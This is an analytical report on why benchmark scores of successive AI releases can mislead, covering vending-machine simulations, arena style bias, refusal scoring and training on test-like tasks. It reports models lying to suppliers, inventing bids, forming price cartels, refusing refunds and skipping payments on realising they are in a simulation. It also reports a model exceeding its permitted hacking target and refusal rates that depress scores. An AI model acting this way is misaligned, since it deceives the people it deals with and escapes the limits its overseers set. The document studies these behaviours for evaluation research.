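A general loss of ability is unlikely, because Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most tests of paid work. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents was almost nine points higher, and it scored 15.5% on AutomationBench's private tasks, compared with 9.9% for Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026) reports that it scored 69% on GDPval-AA, six points more than Opus 4.7. But none of these tests lasts a simulated year, and Opus 4.8 could have become worse at keeping track of very long tasks while improving at shorter ones.

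The results at different effort settings support this. Going from high to max effort raised Opus 4.7's balance by $2,966 and lowered Opus 4.8's by $2,795. Opus 4.8 therefore trails Opus 4.7 by $7,945 at max effort but by only $2,184 at high. In the terms of the previous section, this is a large interaction between model and effort setting. A tester who tried only max effort would have found a decline nearly four times as large as the one found at high effort.

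Andon Labs suspects that memory is the reason. At max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense the model's history into a summary more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 may have lost information about its suppliers as a result. Petersson's original study is some evidence against this explanation. It found no clear link between a model's failures and the moment its memory filled up, but it tested much older models.

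Stronger scruples could also have cost money, because lying to suppliers can work. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, a saving of 26%. Opus 4.7 may have negotiated some of its better prices by lying and others by persisting.

But honesty can't explain an empty machine, duplicate notes or a $9,000 membership fee. Andon Labs also doubts that Opus 4.8 had strong scruples. When the model refused unethical actions, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas older Claude models had given ethical reasons. In one Arena game, it considered whether another agent could report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed the deal, and raised its drink prices by about 34%.

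The evidence for weaker resistance to manipulation is more direct. Payments to fraudulent wholesalers directly reduced the balance. If the run with the $9,000 membership was one of the five at max effort, that payment alone lowered the average by more than $1,800, over a fifth of the gap with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable in Anthropic's separate security tests to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice. Andon Labs had already seen a similar weakness in GPT-5.1, whose poor results it blamed mostly on too much trust in its suppliers.

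On this evidence, Opus 4.8's fall was probably caused more by scams, bad bargaining and poor memory than by moral restraint. How much each contributed is unclear.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Andon Labs could measure each cause by running Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in altered versions of the simulation and recording how much the gap between them shrinks.

| Change made for both models | Cause of the gap that it removes |
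|---|---|
| Replace dishonest suppliers with honest ones that still bargain | Falling for scams |
| Check every email and block false claims about prices or rivals' offers | Unwillingness to lie |
| Keep the whole year's history available, with no compaction | Forgetting |
| Use honest suppliers with fixed, public prices | Scams, lies to suppliers and bargaining skill |

If a gap remained after the last change, it would come from differences in how well the models stock the machine, set prices and deal with customers. If blocking false claims lowered Opus 4.7's profits but not Opus 4.8's, the difference would be the profit Opus 4.8 gave up by being honest. Telling both models not to lie would be a weaker test, because one might obey better than the other.

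Five runs per model would not be enough. If an average over five runs has a standard error of about $1,200, a change in the gap between two models has a standard error of about $2,400, because it is calculated from four averages. Reducing that to $1,000 would take nearly 30 runs of each model in each version. One run with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees to Anthropic, which may be why nobody does this routinely.

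Anthropic could also test its explanation by training two copies of the same model, one with the business training and one without. If the business training causes both the profits and the dishonesty, the copy that received it should earn more and lie more.

### Opus 5 and the models after it

Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Opus 5 followed in July and regained the skills, with the highest score of any Claude model, but the misconduct also returned. Opus 5 invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers, and it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

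The $11,182 is Opus 5's score in the single-player version, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as the result of a year of competition between models. In the Arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 and lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

The mistake makes misconduct look more profitable than it was. The single-player version has no competitors, so Opus 5's cartels and its 11 broken truces can't have contributed to the record, though its false claims to suppliers could have.

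Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance.

Across all the recent releases, bad conduct and high profits don't go together reliably.

| Release | Single-player balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and price cartels |
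| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Some price-fixing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started price cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, joined cartels, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refused collusion |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
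| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |

GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did so without lying, so honesty doesn't prevent a high score. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in its Arena games, yet it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Astra might have earned even more by lying, so the table doesn't show that lying is useless. But Astra's result makes honesty a poor explanation for Opus 4.8's low score.

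The findings about conduct are also uncertain. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so that forgetting a figure doesn't count as lying. But the number of runs is small. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, Fable 5 would lead by at least that much by chance about 5% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, although a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

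Models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed. Both results could be right, since a model may behave well in a standard audit and badly in a game whose only goal is money, and neither setting is quite like a real shop.

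A business owner would also subtract the cost of the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After these fees, Astra's lead over Sol falls from $1,087 to $381.

### Measuring tendency and ability separately

A single bank balance can't show whether a model failed to get a discount or chose not to lie for one. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) designed *EconEvals* partly to separate a model's tendencies from its abilities. In their "litmus tests", a model makes economic decisions with two conflicting goals and no instruction about which matters more.

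In one test, the model assigns tasks to workers who differ in productivity. Giving most of the work to the fastest workers earns the company more, while spreading it out makes the workers' pay more equal. Each test produces three scores:

- The **litmus score** shows where the model's choices fall between the two goals, such as efficiency and equality.
- The **reliability score** shows how consistent those choices are.
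- The **competency score** shows how well the model does the same task when it has only one clearly stated goal.

Suppose a new release distributes pay more equally than the old one. If both have high competency scores, both were capable of maximising the company's revenue, so the difference reflects their tendencies. If the new release has a low competency score, the more equal pay may be the result of a failed attempt to maximise revenue. If it has a low reliability score, its choices may not reflect any stable tendency.

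Vending-Bench could report similar competency and litmus scores. The competency score would be the balance a model earns when it can use only honest methods. The litmus score would be how much profit it gives up to stay honest when lying is possible. Opus 4.8 would probably have a low competency score at max effort. Opus 4.7's competency score is hard to guess because nobody knows how much of its profit depended on deception.

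The method works best in small, artificial tasks where researchers can define the goals exactly. Real businesses have many goals, and a model's tendencies may change with the wording of its instructions. A model told to do whatever it takes might trade honesty for profit much more readily than one told to run a respectable shop.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store, using real money, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts.

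Business improved considerably in the second phase, but Anthropic had changed much more than the model. Claudius ran on newer Claude models, and it also had stricter procedures, software for tracking customers and another agent acting as its chief executive. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic credits changes to the set-up with stabilising the business and says there was no completely clean boundary between the phases.

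Nobody can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from the model, or rerun the first month with the same customers. Those customers also had months to learn how Claudius worked, which could have helped or hurt the business.

Adding an AI chief executive did not always work. In December 2025, Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal installed a similar shop in the newspaper's offices, with one agent running it and another as that agent's boss. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

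Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent named Luna a real shop in San Francisco, with $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees. The experiment should reveal failures that a simulation misses, such as trouble with staff. It will provide little evidence about whether successive releases improve, because there is only one shop. If Andon Labs upgraded the model and sales rose the next month, the cause could be the upgrade, the season or the publicity.

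### Two charity fundraisers

AI Village is a public project in which models from several companies work together on the open internet. In 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The 2026 agents were much more capable but raised $510.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to a loss of human interest. Most of the 2025 donations had come from people watching the agents, who could also prompt and help them in the project's chat. By 2026 the chat was for agents only. AI agents had also become common at work, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty.

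The newer agents did better by other measures. They built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and if graders had compared these with the 2025 agents' work, they might well have preferred them. But the amount raised depends on how many people are watching and how generous they feel. Since the audience and the amount of human help changed too, the drop from $2,000 to $510 is not evidence that newer models are worse at fundraising.

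Tekofsky also describes habits that differ between model families. Claude Sonnet 3.7 attracted hundreds of followers on Twitter in 2025, while GPT-5.4 got barely ten a year later. In 2025, GPT-4o kept going idle and GPT-4.1 got stuck in loops. GPT-5.4 did neither, but spent much of its time searching the project's history to monitor the other agents. Gemini 3.1 kept a long list of discussion threads to avoid. The list began as a sensible note about pointless conversations and turned into a warning about "context collapse" when the model condensed its memory.

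Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for AI agents. A test that rewards steady output might score this highly, but it did little for the charity. The agents had spent the previous week on sites for AI agents and kept using them during the fundraiser, so most of their appeals went to other agents, which had no money to give.

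## How style, caution and refusals affect scores

A model's habits affect its score even when it only has to produce a document. GDPval's graders may have recognised some models by their phrasing, and all of them could see how the files looked. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as calculating correctly and following instructions. A new release could gain on GDPval by improving either, and the total score would not show which.

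Win rates varied widely by file type. According to The Decoder (2025), Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5's was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. Which model leads can therefore depend on the mix of files. In a test with only plain text and Excel tasks, Claude would lead if fewer than about 53% of the tasks were plain text, and GPT-5 would lead if more were.

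The Decoder suggests that the models' layout sways graders, and that models lose this advantage in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the models may be worse at that work. Grading the same content with and without formatting would separate the two explanations. In the closest experiment, GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points with a formatting prompt, but the prompt also included an instruction to check the work against the request, and the scaffold changed too.

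### When appearance is part of the work

A client who orders slides for a board meeting pays partly for how they look. A grader who marks them down because text runs off the edge is measuring a real flaw that somebody would have to fix. Appearance becomes a bias when it changes the grader's opinion of something else, such as whether the figures are right. GPT-5.5's bathroom design for the Remote Labor Index could have misled a hurried evaluator in this way, because the picture was attractive but the 3D model was unusable.

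Clients may also discover mistakes that graders never learn about. If a well-presented forecast contains the wrong growth rate, the client may find out months later and suffer the consequences, whereas the grader spends only an hour or two on the comparison. Graders are therefore likely to give too much weight to what they can see immediately, especially in work that is slow to check.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

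Most of the evidence on style comes from chat arenas, websites where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arenas collect enough votes to estimate the effects of length and formatting, although chat answers are not finished professional work.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style variables to the regression that produces that site's ratings:

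log-odds that A beats B = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁ × Δlength + *γ*₂ × Δheadings + *γ*₃ × Δbold + *γ*₄ × Δlists

Each *β* is a model's strength, each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *γ* is how strongly that feature is linked with winning. The regression estimates the *β* and *γ* values together from the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the *β* values. Li and colleagues divided each difference by the two answers' combined total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500.

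Length mattered most. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.28 times the odds of winning (e^0.249), an advantage of about 43 Elo points. *RSI Arena* applied the same method to two stages of its own voting and got coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39, though the first estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

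After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

Style can also change from one generation of models to the next. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, and adds emoji and positive or negative tone to the variables it adjusts for. Without such an adjustment, a new release could appear better than the last one merely because it is more cheerful.

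The most detailed recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, after accounting for the models and the other features.

| Feature of the answer | Change in odds of winning |
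|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headings | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (could be chance) |

An answer that led by one standard deviation on each of the first four features would have about 1.5 times the odds of winning, equivalent to 70 Elo points. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 254 points on GDPval-AA. Nobody has tested whether the AI judge there favors these features as much as French chat users do. If it does, style could explain part of Sol's lead, though not most of it, and could explain most of GPT-5.6 Luna's 98-point lead.

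The adjustment can change an individual model's rank substantially. The full version moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

### Whether the adjustment removes real quality

If longer answers win more often because they mention an exception that shorter ones miss, the regression still attributes those wins to length. It then lowers the score of every model that tends to write long answers, whether those answers are more thorough or just padded. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better.

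Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also slightly reduced agreement with the other six benchmarks they used, though all of these differences could be due to chance. The adjustment clearly changes the ranking, but these results don't suggest that it makes the ranking a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

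They also found that bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps users stop noticing bold text once they start working with the answers, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

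### A price on length

Longer answers can score higher even under a rubric, because they have more chances to satisfy an item. This affects HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which an AI judge marks responses to 525 conversations written by physicians. The official adjustment for length subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, tested two general models without extended reasoning. The adjustment reversed their order.

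| Model | Raw score | Length-adjusted score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3.3 |

At 1.47 points per 500 characters, these losses imply that Opus 5's answers averaged about 3,500 characters over the limit and Sol's about 1,100. The adjusted order is right only if most of Opus 5's extra text was useless to a busy doctor. Some of it probably was, but a question about a patient taking eight medicines may need a long answer, and the penalty is the same for that answer.

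A fixed length penalty has the advantage of staying the same for every release, whereas the arenas estimate the effect of length again from each new set of votes. A developer can therefore work out in advance that another 500 characters must raise the score by at least 1.47 points to offset the penalty.

### Questions and doubts

Caution can lower scores because many tests don't let a model check what the client wants. In a GDPval task, nobody answers the model's questions. Suppose a request has two plausible readings, and 60% of clients mean the first. A model that always assumes the first reading can be right up to 60% of the time, while a model that asks scores zero, although it would serve every real client correctly after one reply. If reviewing a deliverable takes 109 minutes, GDPval's average, clients of the guessing model would spend an average of about 44 minutes per task reviewing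 work that answers the wrong question, whereas replying to the other model's question might take two minutes.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill in routine gaps and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply, but it holds off on consequential decisions until it gets one. This is useful to a client, but on a one-shot test, a release that stopped to ask on 5% of tasks would lose 3.5 points if it would otherwise have passed 70% of those tasks. That is more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on GDPval.

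Staying within permitted limits can also lower a model's score. OpenAI built an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible security task and can go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's conduct could earn extra passes on a benchmark that checks only whether the model found the answer, though a company whose servers were outside the permitted target would object to it.

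Some tests give credit for caution. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, progress in health answers includes recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence. Physicians can write such requirements into a rubric, but they have to do it carefully, because a model can also express doubt instead of giving a definite answer, as happened on APEX-Agents when models gave two valuations instead of one.

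### Four ways to count a refusal

A refusal is an extreme form of caution. It may come from the model itself or from a safety filter, separate software that blocks requests about subjects such as hacking or dangerous biology. Testers then have to decide how to treat a task that the model might have been able to complete.

The way evaluators score refusals can change whether a new release looks better or worse than the old one. Suppose both releases are right on 60% of the questions they answer, but the new one refuses more often. The new release scores lower if refusals count as wrong answers, but the two tie if refusals are excluded.

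| Treatment of refusals | Old release, refuses 10% | New release, refuses 30% | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 54% | 42% | −12 points |
| Leave out | 60% | 60% | None |
| Count as successes | 64% | 72% | +8 points |

In safety tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating what a model could do if somebody got past its refusals. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes this policy and argues that the few large gains in Astra's biology results are probably artefacts of it.

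A fourth option is to let another model answer the refused questions. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback whenever Anthropic's service refused a question put to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, below the older Fable 5's 60.9%, and Opus 5 alone scored 56.4%. The fallback answers could have lowered Fable 5.1's score, but they probably don't account for the whole decline unless refusals were very common. If Fable 5.1 was as good as Fable 5 on the questions it answered, and Opus 5 scored its usual average on the rest, Opus 5 would have had to answer 62% of the questions to produce a drop that large.

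Sometimes a model refuses too many questions to be scored. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life science and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI used scores from Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, but most Fable customers can't buy Mythos.

### How far refusals can move a ranking

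On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered both models' scores, and that Astra comes first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to its looser filters.

If Astra leads in the other eight fields, Opus 5.5 must be far ahead in the three filtered ones. Its published overall lead is 2.4 points across eleven equally weighted fields, which is a total of 26.4 points. To make up that total, it must lead Astra by an average of more than 8.8 points in the three filtered fields, when the winning overall score was only 12. Either the filters blocked Astra more often than Opus 5.5, or Opus 5.5 is much better at that work.

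Which ranking is more useful depends on the customer. A chip designer can ignore the filtered fields, but a biology company gets no benefit from ability that a filter prevents it from using.

Agents' Last Exam removes tasks instead. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. If Fable averaged *F* percent on 113 tasks and *m* percent on the missing nine, its full score would be

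(113 × *F* + 9 × *m*) / 122

OpenAI reported that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 59.3% in September. If the test and scoring stayed the same, the new Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Fable would have scored 62% with perfect results on the nine tasks and 54.7% with zeros, so the new Astra's lead over Fable would be between 2.5 and 9.8 points.

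A fairer comparison would also remove the nine tasks from Astra's score. Its average on the other 113 would be 61.7% if it had perfect scores on the nine, and 69.6% if it had zeros on them. Astra would still lead Fable by 2.7 to 10.6 points, but nine missing tasks could have reversed a smaller lead, such as two points.

### What "Claudiness" measures

Epoch AI found a second factor in benchmark scores, weaker than general ability, and named it "Claudiness". It is a weighted sum of scores, not a measure of personality. The largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which test office work and computer use. VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26) have negative weights. Claude models scored highest on this factor, and the five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

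The data doesn't cover how a model writes, how honest it is or when it refuses. A persistent model might do well at computer use, but so might one that Anthropic trained heavily on it, and the analysis can't tell which explanation is right. The factor is also weak. Epoch AI called it borderline significant after comparing it with factors found in random data of the same shape, and many of the scores were estimates filled in from similar models. The five models that score highest on the factor range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so it can't show whether Claude's character changed between the 2026 releases.

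### Whether models have measurable personalities

Researchers often try to measure personality more directly by giving models questionnaires designed for people. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a standard 300-item personality inventory and a set of risk-taking tests, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

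Good questionnaires ask about a trait in both directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Somebody who agrees with both has a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. If *F* is the average answer to items worded in the direction of the trait, *R* the average answer to items worded the opposite way, and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

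trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2  and  bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Some items in an anxiety questionnaire describe anxiety and others describe calm. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement, a model that answers 4 to both kinds has a trait score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of +1 towards agreeing. If the questionnaire had only the items that describe anxiety, the model would score as anxious.

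People who agree more with one kind of item (high *F*) tend to agree less with its opposite (low *R*). For anxiety and related feelings, the correlation between *F* and *R* was −0.82 among people. Among models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite. The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits in the inventory, this share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

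The result is less certain for the commercial models that lead most tests of paid work, because the study included only ten of them, too few for firm conclusions. Those ten had about half as much bias as the open-weight models, but still more than the average person. Meyer and colleagues also warn against inferring that models have no stable dispositions, because items such as "I like to go to parties" may be bad questions for software.

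Other researchers are more optimistic. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models gave recognisable profiles when they repeated the same questionnaires, although the profiles varied with the language and the answer format. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, but says they may reflect common patterns of language. Stability doesn't settle the dispute, because Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was stable too, and a model that always leans towards "agree" will produce the same misleading profile every time.

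Testers can measure personality, in the narrower sense of regular habits, without questionnaires. They can compare two releases on how long their answers are, how often they refuse, or how often they lie to a supplier in Vending-Bench. These tests also need balancing. In the risk-taking tasks, some models favoured an option because of its label or position, regardless of the payoffs. A tester who always lists the safe choice as option A could conclude that a new release is more cautious when it has only become more likely to pick option A.

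## Whether higher scores carry over to paid work

A new release can score higher than its predecessor with the same scaffold, budget and grader and still be no more useful at work. It may have improved only on tasks like those in the test. Or it may have improved at many things, but users may spend so long giving instructions and checking results that they get little more done.

### Practice on the kind of task tested

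Developers can raise a model's test score without seeing any of the answers, by training it on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". A developer that expects multiple-choice exams may train on other multiple-choice questions, or choose training text by how much it raises exam scores. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, but it distorts comparisons if one model has had more practice than another.

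They tested 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on two exams, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher, so the researchers compared older and newer models at equal amounts of it:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *C* the computation used in training, and *c* the point at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so *θ* is the average lead of the newer models.

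The proposed correction is to train every model on the same practice questions before the test. These were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice exams for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after all models practise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
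| The same, after all models practise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost vanished, because practice helped the older models much more. The last two rows show a check on the method, in which the researchers deliberately created a similar lead by letting some of the older models practise, then removed it by training all of them.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the original lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones in the usual format, where the model's answer is the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had a large lead on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

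Newer releases may still be better than older ones despite these results, because developers usually train new flagships with more computation, and the comparison removes that advantage. The tests were also exams rather than paid work. The correction is of limited use to customers, because an accountant who buys a model already trained to work with spreadsheets benefits from that training even if an older model could have learned the same skill.

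### Training tasks for office work

AI developers now buy training tasks based on office work. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that build training tasks. Maths and coding tasks came first, but demand was growing for office workflows such as filing expense reports or building pivot tables. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. Some of the sellers, such as Mercor and Surge AI, also make tests.

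Nothing in this suggests that either company sells the answers to its own tests. But if developers began buying office tasks in bulk only recently, their later models have had practice that the earlier ones lacked, and that practice explains part of the gap between their scores on office benchmarks. Developers can more easily match the practice to a test when its tasks are published, and all 480 tasks in the original APEX-Agents are public.

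Training on practice tasks can raise these scores substantially. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models generate 112,686 office tasks from 612 occupations, with reference files. They then trained smaller models to imitate how another model, the "teacher", did the tasks. This raised the score of a model with 35 billion parameters from 879 to 1,565 on GDPval-AA v2.1. At those ratings, the trained version would win about 98% of comparisons with the untrained one, although the two have the same size and design. Using a better teacher on the same tasks added another 235 points.

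*WorkGenesis* (2026) reports that similar training put a 35-billion-parameter model ahead of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on GDPval-AA v2, APEX-Agents and JobBench, another test of professional work. The smaller model may have become better at office work than the larger one, or it may have learned what these benchmarks reward, such as a complete set of files in the expected formats, and remained weaker at everything else. Because all three tests involve similar work, high scores on them can't show which explanation is right.

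In a more informative experiment, Surge AI trained an open-weight model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*). It then tested the model on 40 unused tasks from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
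| Unused tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 3.4 |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The training helped everywhere, but much more on tasks like the ones it used. Among the outside benchmarks, Toolathlon showed the largest gain, but it had also inspired the training tasks, which reused some of its software. If frontier models respond to training in the same way, a large gain on the kind of office task they trained on would come with a real but much smaller gain on other tasks.

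Part of what carried over seems to be a habit of testing work, which would help in most jobs. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model formally tested its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the gain of 17.5 points is only seven more tasks out of 40. Surge AI also sells training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they teach general skills.

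### Hidden and fresh tasks

If practice explains a model's lead, the lead should shrink on tasks its developer couldn't have prepared for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a pattern like this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

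Two of CAISI's tests used non-public tasks. DeepSeek V4 scored 46% on the abstract reasoning test, against 63% for Opus 4.6, and 44% on the programming test, against 60%. On GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, the two models were within a point. But DeepSeek V4 also trailed by 14 points on a hacking test that CAISI built from a public collection of challenges. The secrecy of the tasks is therefore only one possible explanation. DeepSeek V4 may be weaker in those subjects, and DeepSeek may have published the results that suited it.

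Fresh tasks don't always lower scores. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) gave three agents 41 public engineering problems and 41 newly generated ones of the same types. All three did at least as well on the new problems. The strongest, Codex, averaged 0.995 out of 1 on them and 0.973 on the public set. This is good evidence that Codex hadn't memorised the public answers, but it doesn't rule out that Codex had practised on the same types of problem, since that practice would help with the new problems too.

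*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) instead uses new tasks that experts wrote for codebases the agents had not seen. Its top two models were also the top two on an existing coding benchmark, DeepSWE, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from third place to sixth. The two tests also differ in scaffold and scoring, so something other than the new tasks may have caused the fall. The top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied on average, but their scores were at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks. A company that switched from one to the other could therefore see a large change in its own work.

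None of these studies compares two successive releases on both public and hidden tasks, which would be the most useful comparison here. If a new release gains 20 points on the public tasks and 8 on hidden tasks of equal difficulty, about 12 of those 20 points depend on familiarity with the public tasks.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't acceptable

Even on an unfamiliar task, a passing answer may not be one that anyone would use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the changes had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

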